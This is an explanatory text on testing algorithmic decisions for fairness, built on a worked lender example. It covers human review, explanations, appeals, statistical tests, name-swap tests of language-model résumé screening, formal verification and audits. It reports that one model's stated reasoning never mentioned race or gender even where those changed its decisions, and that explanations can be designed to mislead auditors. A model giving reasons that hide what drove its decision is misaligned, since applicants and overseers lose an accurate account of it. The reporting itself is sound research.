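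*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, suggests that a model can also introduce a bias its users did not have. In the experiment, 528 online participants screened résumés for 16 occupations in 1,526 scenarios. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of all races at equal rates. When the simulated AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. In some conditions they did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

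Neither experiment involved real applicants. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired may take more care, but one with 200 résumés to read in a morning may take less. The results still give little reason to assume that reviewers will correct a biased model.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues from earlier evidence of this kind that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Green concludes that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge, and that they shift blame for errors to front-line staff. Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then have the public review both.

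*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also warns of an illusion of control, in which overseers have responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. The paper is more hopeful, though, and counts oversight as effective if it makes harms fewer and less severe. It distinguishes between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement so that the pair does better than either alone. The lender's reviewer is there to detect errors, but someone who decides one case at a time cannot see patterns such as the system refusing group B too often. The paper assigns that kind of monitoring to people who work with aggregate data.

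Green's argument means that the lender cannot count reviewers as a safeguard against group disparities in its assurance case unless it has measured their effect on those disparities. The lender still needs reviewers to notice when an applicant's credit file is out of date or when a drop in income was due to parental leave.

### Conditions under which review helps

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to simulated candidates. Each participant decided cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias. Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone. Their decisions were also slightly fairer with the charts than with recommendations only, and the charts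 improved performance on the task.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that people can correct a discriminatory model. The researchers balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures in the charts at random, so the charts may have worked as a general reminder to be fair. Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect when participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening résumés. Those participants became up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. Reviewers who see the same reminder hundreds of times may stop noticing it.

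Ordinary explanations of a recommendation have a weaker record. Daish and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, explanations did not significantly change people's trust in the AI and could make joint decisions less accurate. In the other, people accepted advice more readily when it was explained, but they did not become more accurate.

Making people think before they see the AI's advice seems to work better than explaining the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared simple explanations with "cognitive forcing", such as asking for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Participants were replacing ingredients in meals, so the effect may differ for loan decisions, but loan staff will probably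 dislike the extra step too.

### Designing the lender's review

The reviewer should therefore read the application and record a provisional decision with reasons before seeing the score. The software then shows the model's proposal, and the reviewer confirms or changes the decision. The log keeps the provisional and final decisions, so the lender can see how often reviewers move towards the model and, once repayment data arrive, whether those changes were right. In Colorado, a provisional decision made without the score would also be good evidence of independent analysis.

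Reviewers also need information that the model lacks, because a person who reads only the model's inputs can do little more than repeat its calculation. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gives the example of a landlord whose software recommends not renewing a lease because of past violations. An investigation has cleared the tenant of some of them, but the software does not have that information. Running the software again would not help, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence. The lender's reviewer might ask for a recent payslip or phone the applicant about a gap in employment.

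Cutting the review of each proposed refusal from half an hour to ten minutes would save almost 900 hours a quarter but leave no time for a phone call. The screen should require a written reason for confirming a refusal as well as for overturning one. Otherwise, tired staff will confirm refusals with one click to avoid writing a paragraph.

Reviewers are unlikely to use their authority to overturn refusals if doing so is risky for them. Suppose managers ask reviewers to justify every overturned refusal that ends in default, but never learn about the creditworthy people whom reviewers refused. The reviewers will soon stop overturning refusals. The lender can instead judge reviewers on samples of both overturned and upheld refusals. For reviews after a refusal, the August draft would have required an independent reviewer who is not a subordinate of the original decision-maker, and protection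 from retaliation and from steering by senior management. It would also have banned automated help with the review, and the adopted rules keep that ban.

### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers overturn, is a poor measure of human review, though managers and auditors often look at it. Four imaginary reviewers illustrate why. The lender's system proposes 2,680 refusals a quarter, of which 760 are wrong.

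| Reviewer | Override rate | Creditworthy applicants approved | Bad loans added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 28% | 760 | 0 |
| Overturns at random | 28% | 216 | 544 |
| Overturns only obvious errors | 5% | 127 | 7 |
| Overturns at random, but less often | 5% | 38 | 96 |

The rate at which reviewers overrule the software can be low because of cautious experts, careless staff or a very accurate model, and high because of skill, guesswork or a bad model. The August draft nevertheless stated that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". Staney reports that the adopted rules count a decision against the software as evidence of genuine human involvement. An employer could produce such evidence by overturning a few cases at random.

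High agreement between reviewers and the system is also ambiguous. If a reviewer decided all 10,000 applications without seeing the system's score, was right as often as the system (87.6%), and made unrelated mistakes, the two would agree in about 78% of cases. Reviewers who see the score and agree with it in 99% of cases may be copying it. But agreement can also rise without copying, because two judges who read the same file will often make the same mistakes.

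The lender should break override rates down by group, without expecting them to be equal. A third of the proposed refusals in group A are wrong (640 of 1,920), compared with 16% in group B (120 of 760), so even a perfect reviewer would overturn about twice as large a share in group A. The more important measure is the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers correct in each group. If they corrected half of those in group A and none in group B, group A's rate of wrongful refusals would fall from 10% to 5%, while group B's stayed at 10%. Nobody would be worse off, but the five-point gap would breach the lender's three-point limit, even though the model wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants at the same rate in both groups.

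Seeded test cases measure this more directly. Each month the lender could mix 50 invented files into the reviewers' queue, 25 with a planted error, such as another person's default in the credit record, and 25 that deserve refusal. A reviewer who confirms everything catches none of the errors, while one who overturns 28% at random catches about seven and wrongly overturns about seven of the sound refusals. A reviewer who catches 20 errors and wrongly overturns two refusals is clearly useful, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be between about 60% and 93%. The files must look like real ones, and half of each kind should carry the characteristics of group B.

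### What a refused applicant is entitled to know

For decades, US lenders have given applicants reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or offer to supply them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows the lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it counted, so applicants may not learn what would have changed the result.

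Colorado's August draft was stricter about accuracy. Under it, a company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would not comply. The draft also required companies to disclose any factor that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. This would reveal a knockout rule like Earnest's, which a list of the model's main factors could omit.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by most high-risk uses in Annex III a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if other EU law does not already provide such a right.

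The GDPR often entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The court suggested telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

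### One refusal, explained in two ways

The lender's applicant who scored 0.68 missed the 0.70 threshold by 0.02. In this example, the model just adds up four inputs. A **feature attribution** divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among those inputs. The reference here is either the average score of all applicants, which is 0.76, or the average of applicants who score exactly 0.70.

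| Input | This applicant | Effect on the score | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | +0.015 per €100 | −0.030 (average €2,600) | −0.045 (average €2,700) |
| Share of card limit used | 70% | −0.010 per 10 points | −0.030 (average 40%) | −0.005 (average 65%) |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | +0.010 per year | −0.040 (average 7 years) | 0 (average 3 years) |
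| Time in current job | 6 years | +0.010 per year | +0.020 (average 4 years) | +0.030 (average 3 years) |
| Total | | | −0.080 | −0.020 |

The main reason for refusing this applicant is a short credit history if they are compared with all applicants, but income if they are compared with those who barely passed. In the second comparison, credit history does not matter at all. Both calculations are correct, and the commentary to Regulation B accepts either kind of reference group, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give this applicant different reasons.

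A **counterfactual explanation** instead describes a change that would have led to approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form in 2017, partly because it does not require anyone to understand the whole model. The applicant needs another 0.02, which could come from about €134 more income a month, two more years of credit history, two more years in the job, or using 50% of the card limit instead of 70%. If the limit is €5,000, the last option means paying off €1,000. This kind of explanation is close to what the court suggested, and it does not depend on a reference group. But several answers are correct, and the lender chooses which one the applicant sees.

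### Testing whether the explanation is any good

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the system did. The test is to change the input named in the notice, rerun the model and see whether the score moves as stated.

When inputs interact, attributions can misstate how much changing one input would change the score. Suppose that in a different model, low income alone lowers a score by 0.02, high card use alone lowers it by 0.02, and the two together lower it by 0.08. Shapley values, a common attribution method, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The input added first accounts for 0.02 and the other for 0.06, so each gets an average of 0.04, and together they account for the full 0.08. But an applicant with both who reduced card use to the reference level would gain 0.06, not 0.04.

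Other methods explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it. If the simpler model agrees with the real one on 95% of refusals, the other 5%, or 134 people a quarter, get their reasons from a model that would have approved them. Developers can also design explanations to mislead outside auditors.

An explanation may describe the model accurately but give the wrong reason for the decision. A fixed rule may have refused the applicant before scoring, or the reviewer may have upheld the refusal because a payslip looked suspicious. The lender should generate each notice from the decision log, which records the step that produced the refusal, and have a tester check a sample of notices against the log.

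An explanation also has to be stable. The lender can repeat the calculation with a different random starting point, or change the applicant's income by €1, and count how often the first reason changes. It should do the same with retrained models of equal accuracy, because the same refusal can result from different factors in different models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) reports that popular explanation methods often give different results about which inputs matter most, and that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the differences. The lender should at least choose the method and reference group in advance, so that nobody can pick the most convenient reason afterwards.

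An actionable explanation must name something the person can change in a reasonable time. Paying off €1,000 may be possible within months, but the only way to get a longer credit history is to wait. The advice can also go out of date if the lender retrains its model. If card use then counts half as much, the same repayment raises the score only to 0.69, and the applicant is refused again. The lender could promise to honour its advice for six months if nothing else in the file gets worse, but it would then have to make some loans that the new model would reject.

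Companies worry that applicants will game a system they understand. Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. The risk of gaming depends on the input. Someone who pays off a card from savings may have become a safer borrower, but someone who moves the debt to another lender for a week has not. If an input is that easy to manipulate, the lender should find a better measure of debt, since applicants will eventually discover the weakness.

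### Correcting the data and appealing

Suppose the card company has raised the applicant's limit to €7,000 but the credit bureau's record still shows €5,000. The €3,500 balance is then 50% of the limit, not 70%, and the correct score is 0.70. The applicant only needs to get the record corrected, not pay anything off. They can discover the error only if the notice gives the figure the lender used, because "card use" alone would look like a fair reason.

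Under Colorado's August draft, the company then corrects the data in its systems, reruns the decision process and sends the applicant the result. If it obtained the data from someone else and has no documents to support them, the applicant's statement is enough to show that the data are wrong. Zweifel-Keegan notes that people in Colorado cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant can dispute the €5,000 but not the 0.68. If the data are correct and the conclusion is wrong, the applicant has to ask for human review.

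Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people with a right to review must be able to identify the grounds of the decision, investigate what may be wrong and raise a relevant objection, so an invitation to appeal is not enough. The lender's notice should therefore include the values it used, their sources and a form for disputing each one. The lender's answer to a dispute should address the evidence the applicant sent. The August draft also required this, and did not accept a general explanation of how the system works.

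The speed of a review also matters. Colorado's adopted rules allow 45 days for a human review. The August draft would have suspended the adverse outcome during the review where possible. That would have protected a tenant whose landlord wants to end a lease, but not someone who needs a loan to repair a car, because suspending a refusal does not provide the money. The lender could limit itself to five working days for appeals that only dispute a figure.

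### Why appeals give a biased picture of errors

Organisations like to cite a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions are good. Suppose 20% of the lender's wrongly refused applicants in group A appeal, but only 5% of those in group B do, perhaps because fewer people in group B expect to be believed. In both groups, 5% of rightly refused applicants also appeal. Assume that the reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

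| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 640 | 120 |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused (all succeed) | 128 | 6 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused (all fail) | 64 | 32 |
| Success rate of appeals | 67% | 16% |
| Wrongful refusal rate after appeals | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The lender made 760 mistakes but sees only 134 successful appeals. A manager who looked only at the appeals would conclude that the system works well for group B, where few people appeal and most appeals fail. The appeals have also created a gap of 1.5 percentage points between groups that the model treated equally. None of the 480 borrowers with loans they could not repay appears in the appeal figures, because people rarely appeal against an approval.

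Real appeal rates can be far lower than in this example. The health research organisation KFF found that people with insurance from the US government's HealthCare.gov marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that people appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 44% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that were mistaken. But the low number of appeals is not evidence that the other denials were correct.

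The lender should therefore estimate its error rate from the random sample of refusals that staff already recheck every month, and use appeals to find faults that nobody thought to test for. One appeal about an outdated card limit may reveal that the bureau has stopped receiving updates from one card company. The lender can then search its log for every refused applicant who has a card from that company, correct their files and decide their cases again, even if they never appealed.

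## Testing whether the system meets its fairness requirement

The lender wants to replace its credit model. Its release requirement allows a new model to wrongly refuse at most 12% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. The developer runs the new model on last quarter's 10,000 applications and finds a rate of 10% in both groups. This result could be due to chance, and it also depends on knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. For now, we assume that the lender knows this, to keep the statistics simpler.

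### The claim, the population and the sample size

The developer first states the claim to be tested and who must prove it. A quarterly report only requires a count. If the lender refused 120 of 1,200 creditworthy people in group B, the rate that quarter was 10%. A release test has to predict the rate for future applicants from a sample, last quarter's applicants. The developer therefore has to show that a model with a true rate above 12% would be unlikely to produce a rate as low as the one observed.

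The test has to match the claim. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two groups' approval rates are exactly equal. With enough applicants, such a test will flag a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. It distinguishes between certifying a violation, where the more serious mistake is a false accusation, and screening for one, where the more serious mistake is missing it. The lender's developer has a third task, showing that there is no violation.

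The test population is every completed application, including those that the fixed rules refuse, except any that the developer used to train or choose the model. The developer also has to test the system in the form in which it will run. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept models, people and thresholds fixed and changed only how the computer stored and processed the numbers. In one experiment, a 24-billion-parameter language model predicted who was employed, and the fairness test allowed selection rates for men and women to differ by up to five percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the model selected 45% of people and failed with a gap of 5.7 points. A compressed 8-bit version selected 54% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points.

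Next, the developer sets the sample size. With 1,200 creditworthy people in group B and a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict, the possible results are as follows.

| Wrongful refusals in group B | Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 125 or fewer | up to 10.4% | The true rate is below 12% |
| 126 to 162 | 10.5% to 13.5% | Undecided |
| 163 or more | 13.6% or higher | The true rate is above 12% |

The new model narrowly passes, with 120 refusals against a limit of 125. Even if its true rate is 10%, it would pass in only about 70% of quarters. Testing on two quarters' applications would raise that to 93%. The lender should decide in advance what to do when the result is undecided, because a manager who is waiting to launch will read 140 refusals as a pass. It makes sense to hold back a new model until there is more evidence, but to keep using a system that is already running while staff collect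 that evidence.

Tests of error rates need more people than tests of approval rates. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) explains that error rates are compared using only people who have the relevant outcome. For example, a sample of 50 people from group B contains about 30 who would repay. If the system refused three of them, the measured error rate would be 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

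The lender's second limit, a difference of at most three points between the groups, requires a separate calculation. With rates of 10% in both groups, the true difference is probably less than 1.9 points in either direction, so the model passes. If the rates were 8% in group A and 10% in group B, the true difference could be between 0.2 and 3.8 points, and the test would be inconclusive because that range extends above the limit.

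### Deciding on the interval, not the point estimate

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If many testers drew samples and calculated such intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a ratio R of two approval rates, pA and pB, among nA and nB people, a common formula is:

R × exp(± 1.96 × √[(1 − pA) / (nA × pA) + (1 − pB) / (nB × pB)])

The lender's approval ratio is 62 / 76 = 0.816, slightly above the four-fifths threshold. If the same approval rates had come from only 200 people in group A and 50 in group B, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.65 to 1.03, so the system might severely disadvantage group B or slightly favour it. With all 10,000 applicants, the interval is about 0.79 to 0.85, which still includes 0.8. The lender can report that its ratio last quarter was 0.816, but to show that the system's underlying ratio is above 0.8, it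 would need the same result from about 35,000 applicants, or three and a half quarters of data.

Verdicts based on a point estimate are also fragile. In one of Zhang and Chu's tests, a change in the arithmetic alone moved a gap from 0.04999 to 0.0501, across the limit of 0.05. They then ran reduced-precision versions of a smaller language model and two simpler kinds of model, and checked which verdicts changed. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit, 6 changed, and none of the other 43 did. A tester who reported "undecided" whenever the interval included the limit would have avoided all six reversals.

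### When the groups get small

People can suffer discrimination because of a combination of characteristics, such as being an older woman from an ethnic minority. If the lender divides people by two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups, it gets 40 subgroups averaging 250 people each. If it then tests each subgroup for unequal treatment at the 5% significance level, it can expect about two false alarms (40 × 0.05) even if the system treats all the subgroups equally. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 87% if the tests are independent.

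The usual corrections use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real problem. Suppose the five smallest of the lender's 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.009 and 0.03. Without a correction, the lender would flag all five subgroups because their p-values are below 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides this 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.00125, so only the first subgroup stays flagged.

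The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.00125, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that falls within its limit, and flags that subgroup and all those with smaller p-values. Here it flags three subgroups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends the procedure because it limits the expected share of flags that are false. It is a good way for the lender to choose which subgroups to investigate, while Bonferroni suits a formal finding of a breach.

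Either correction makes real problems harder to prove. A subgroup of 250 contains about 190 creditworthy people. If the lender tested only that subgroup, 31 wrongful refusals (16%) would be enough to show that the true rate is above 12%. With the Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, the lender would need 38 (20%).

Some subgroups are too small for any test. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method when there are fewer than 30 approvals or refusals in the subgroup or among everyone else, but this does not make up for the missing data. They calculate that if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a subgroup in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members for the result to be statistically significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) adds that a real disparity in a small subgroup can remain unproved, in which case its proposed training method will not correct the disparity.

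The lender should report "too few people to tell" as a separate result, not as a pass. It can name a few important subgroups in advance, combine several quarters of data for them, and have staff read the files of refused applicants in the smallest subgroups.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The lender has no repayment data for the people it refused. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a label. Public data often have the same gap. The mortgage records that Zhang and Chu used show whom lenders approved but not who would have repaid, so testing a system on them measures how closely it agrees with past lenders' decisions.

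The lender knows that 1,080 approved applicants in group B repaid and that it refused 760 people in that group. Let r be the number of those 760 who would have repaid. The rate of wrongful refusals is r / (1,080 + r), which stays within 12% if r is at most 147. The lender therefore has to find out whether more than 19% of the people it refused would have repaid. In the example, the true value of r is 120, or 16% of those refused.

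**Bounds** need the fewest assumptions. If none of the 760 would have repaid, the rate is 0%, and if all of them would have, it is 41%. If the lender assumes that nobody it refused had more than a 70% chance of repaying, the upper bound falls to 33%, which is still far too high to establish whether the system meets the requirement. The bounds are mainly useful for showing how much any precise answer depends on assumptions.

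**Random approvals** give the most trustworthy evidence, because chance alone decides which of the refused applicants get a loan. But the lender has to distinguish 16% from 19%, and it needs about 710 such loans in group B to have an 80% chance of doing so. At the rate of 38 a quarter considered earlier, this would take nearly five years, and about 600 of the borrowers would default. The lender can reduce the harm by approving more people just below the threshold and fewer with very low scores. It then has to weight the results, so that a borrower who had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten people.

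**Comparing lenient and strict reviewers** costs the lender nothing extra if it assigns cases to reviewers at random. Suppose two reviewers each get 400 proposed refusals. The strict one approves 40, of whom 30 repay, and the lenient one approves 160, of whom 90 repay. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups of 400 should contain about the same number of people who would repay, and the lenient reviewer's approvals show that this number is at least 90. The strict reviewer must therefore have refused about 60 or more people who would have repaid. This method can reveal wrongful refusals but can't rule them out, because it gives no information about people whom even the lenient reviewer refused.

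**Outside data**, such as credit bureau files, cover more people. Suppose 300 of the 760 got a similar loan elsewhere and 75 of them repaid it. The other 460 have no record. If 25% of them would have repaid too, the lender wrongly refused 190 people, or 15%, and fails. If only 12.5% of them would have repaid, the wrongful refusal rate is 11% and the lender passes. The lender stops passing when the share of the 460 who would have repaid reaches about 16%. People who found no other loan may well be worse risks, but they may have given up after one refusal. Some of the 300 may have defaulted because the other lender charged more interest.

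The best plan is for the lender to use bureau files for the main estimate, publish the tipping point next to it, and use a small number of random approvals to check whether the assumption about the missing people is plausible. If the verdict changes within the plausible range, the result is "undecided", however many applicants are in the file.

### Name-swap tests for language models

An employer that uses a language model to screen résumés can test, without any outcome data, whether an applicant's name affects the decision. A tester submits each résumé twice, changing only the name, and counts how often the decision changes. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers.

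In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, with one typically Black and one typically white name per pair. GPT-3.5, from 2023, made different decisions about the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. All 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names, which reached 3.01 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 percentage points.

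The researchers followed the procedure above. Because each job advertisement appeared in four pairs, and four answers about one job are not independent, they calculated intervals by resampling whole advertisements. After a Bonferroni correction for 14 models, two of the smaller racial gaps were no longer significant. With only 210 pairs, GPT-3.5's gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. Its rates would produce about eight decisions for the white name and four for the Black one, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance in 39% of tests.

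A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B made different decisions on the two résumés in 3,643 pairs (15%), although the net gap was three points. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, which a tester can measure by submitting the same résumé twice.

Simple tests can miss bias that appears in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models résumés with short instructions, including a warning against discrimination. The gaps in interview rates were about 2% or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6% to 9%. Across all settings,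 gaps reached 12% and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

The effects were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to give reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the instructions also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. The stated reasons also did not help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

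Other studies disagree about the size and direction of the bias. Roy and colleagues found strong effects of presentation order in their résumé experiments, but little or no bias in four models from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. They also cite a large study in which models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a preference for women as widespread, but cites a study in which ChatGPT's assessments reproduced the gendered framing of job advertisements. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on how the employer words the task.

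An employer cannot rely on any of these results for its own system, so it should run the test with its actual instructions, job descriptions and model version. It should also vary other details as well as names. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni group, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges.

If the test finds a gap, a stronger warning in the instructions may not close it. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the models' internal representations of race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5%. The edits lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between almost nothing and 3.7 points. This method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it.

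A name-swap test shows only whether the name changes the decision. A model could ignore names and still reject qualified people from one group far more often because of how it weighs career breaks or particular schools. The same applies if the lender uses a language model to read bank statements. Changing the name on a statement should not change the extracted income, but passing that test doesn't show whether the system meets the 12% limit.

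### What a formal proof of fairness covers

Formal verification tries to cover every possible case, not just the particular ones that tests examine. A verifier takes two copies of the same model and gives both the same income, job and other permitted inputs, but different values for a protected characteristic. It then searches for inputs that lead to different decisions. If it searches a whole region of possible inputs and finds none, it has proved that any two people in that region who differ only in that characteristic get the same decision, including people who have never applied. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) adds that the software must represent the model and the range of inputs exactly, and that the search must be exhaustive.

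The proof must cover the exact property the lender requires. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to find the largest difference between the two copies' outputs and certifies the network if that difference is at most 0.05. This limit would be too loose for the lender, because an applicant who scores 0.68 as a member of one group could score 0.73 as a member of the other and get the loan. The lender would have to prove that both scores always fall on the same side of 0.70.

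Exhaustive searches quickly become impractical as networks grow. In the networks these tools usually handle, each neuron is on or off for a given input, so 50 neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so some searches run out of time and return "unknown".

A faster method calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, one layer at a time. The resulting range includes every output that can occur, but it is often too wide. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the calculated output runs from −1.8 to 1, although the lowest output that can really occur is −0.6. The calculated minimum is too low because the method assumes that two neurons can reach their maximum together, which no permitted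 input makes happen. If the threshold for approval were −1, everyone in the region would be approved, but this method could not prove it.

*NNV3* (2026) presents a verification tool and gives figures for two small networks that predict income from census data. The tool checks the region around one person at a time.

| What may differ between the two people | 24 hidden neurons | 50 hidden neurons |
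|---|---|---|
| Only the protected characteristic | 89% verified, 0.78 seconds each | 87% verified, 0.72 seconds each |
| Also other inputs, by up to 0.05 | 69%, 2.2 seconds | 71%, 22 seconds |
| Also other inputs, by up to 0.10 | 22%, 5.5 seconds | 27%, 99 seconds |

At these speeds, checking the lender's 10,000 applicants with the larger network would take about two hours for the first property and more than 11 days for the last. Some of the unverified cases are real violations, and others are unresolved. The tool does not yet handle attention, the mechanism current language models depend on, so it cannot prove these properties for a language model that screens résumés.

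Akash and colleagues tested 20 networks of 10 to 318 neurons, gave the solver 100 seconds per search, and reported two as certified. But they also report that another tool, Fairify, found violations in both. Either one tool was wrong or the two checked slightly different properties. A tester should therefore run any proposed counterexample through the actual model, which takes a fraction of a second, and treat a certificate from a single tool with some caution.

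Verification is still useful for finding and repairing faults. Ma and colleagues' method changes a network until it can prove that the network decides consistently around a chosen set of people. For other people there is no proof, but in tests on four datasets the method reduced unfair cases by about 96% on average.

The main weakness of these proofs is that they do not detect discrimination through proxies. The proof is trivial for the lender's model because the model never receives group membership. It would still hold if the lender added a rule refusing everyone from certain postcodes, where 60% of group B and 10% of group A live. Ramadan and colleagues give a real example from 2016, when Amazon's software excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free delivery service without explicitly using customers' ethnicity.

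The lender could let the verifier change the postcode together with the group, but the lender would then need a causal model, as it would for counterfactual fairness. A proof about group error rates is possible in principle, but it needs a mathematical description of the whole applicant population and fails if that description is wrong. The lender therefore still needs statistical tests for its 12% limit. Formal verification suits narrower claims, such as that sex never changes the decision in a small model that uses sex as an input.

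### Testing after release

A model that passes before release can fail later because different people apply or because people change their behaviour. If applicants learn to game an input such as card use, that input becomes a worse guide to repayment. Repayment takes 12 months to observe, so the lender will have made about 40,000 more decisions before it can calculate any quarter's error rate. In the meantime, it can track each group's approval rate, inputs and early missed payments. These are only warning signs, because a group's approval rate can change without any change in wrongful refusals.

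Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the evidence better by adding up small deviations. For example, group B has about 400 creditworthy applicants a month, of whom the lender expects to refuse 40. Each month the lender subtracts 44 (the expected 40 plus a margin of 4) from the actual number of refusals and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The lender investigates if the total passes 18. Refusals of 47, 50, 52 and 49 bring the total to 3, 9, 17 and 22, so the lender investigates in the fourth month. A test of any single month would need about 60 refusals to show a breach.

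The lender should set the alarm level by simulation on data from its own past applicants and recalculate it when the mix of applicants changes. In *KAISEN*'s experiments with synthetic patients, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random population the researchers had generated than on the disease. An alarm level tuned on one population did not work reliably on another.

Cano Córdoba proposes going beyond monitoring with "fairness shields", software that changes as few decisions as possible to keep the difference between groups within a limit over a fixed period. A shield would guarantee that limit as long as it can observe the chosen fairness measure in time, which it cannot do for wrongful loan refusals. It would also change decisions about some people because of their group, so it has the same legal problem as separate thresholds.

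Employers that use language models have to repeat their name-swap tests whenever the supplier changes the model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. An employer that kept its correction for GPT-3.5's bias after switching to GPT-4o-mini would have disadvantaged white candidates.

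## Outside audits and certificates

So far the lender has tested its own system. Applicants, regulators and courts may want someone else to check the results, and what an outsider can check depends on the access the lender gives.

| Access | What an auditor can check at the lender | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the requirement, limits and test plan exist and fit together | Tests that staff described but never ran |
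| Queries to the system | Whether changing a name or postcode changes the answer | Who really applies, and whether real applicants get the same answers |
| Aggregate results | Whether the totals support the published rates and intervals | Applications that the lender left out of the totals |
| The model | How it responds to any possible input | Fixed rules and staff overrides outside the model |
| Individual records | Whether the whole system kept to the 12% limit | Falsified records, and whether people who got no loan would have repaid |

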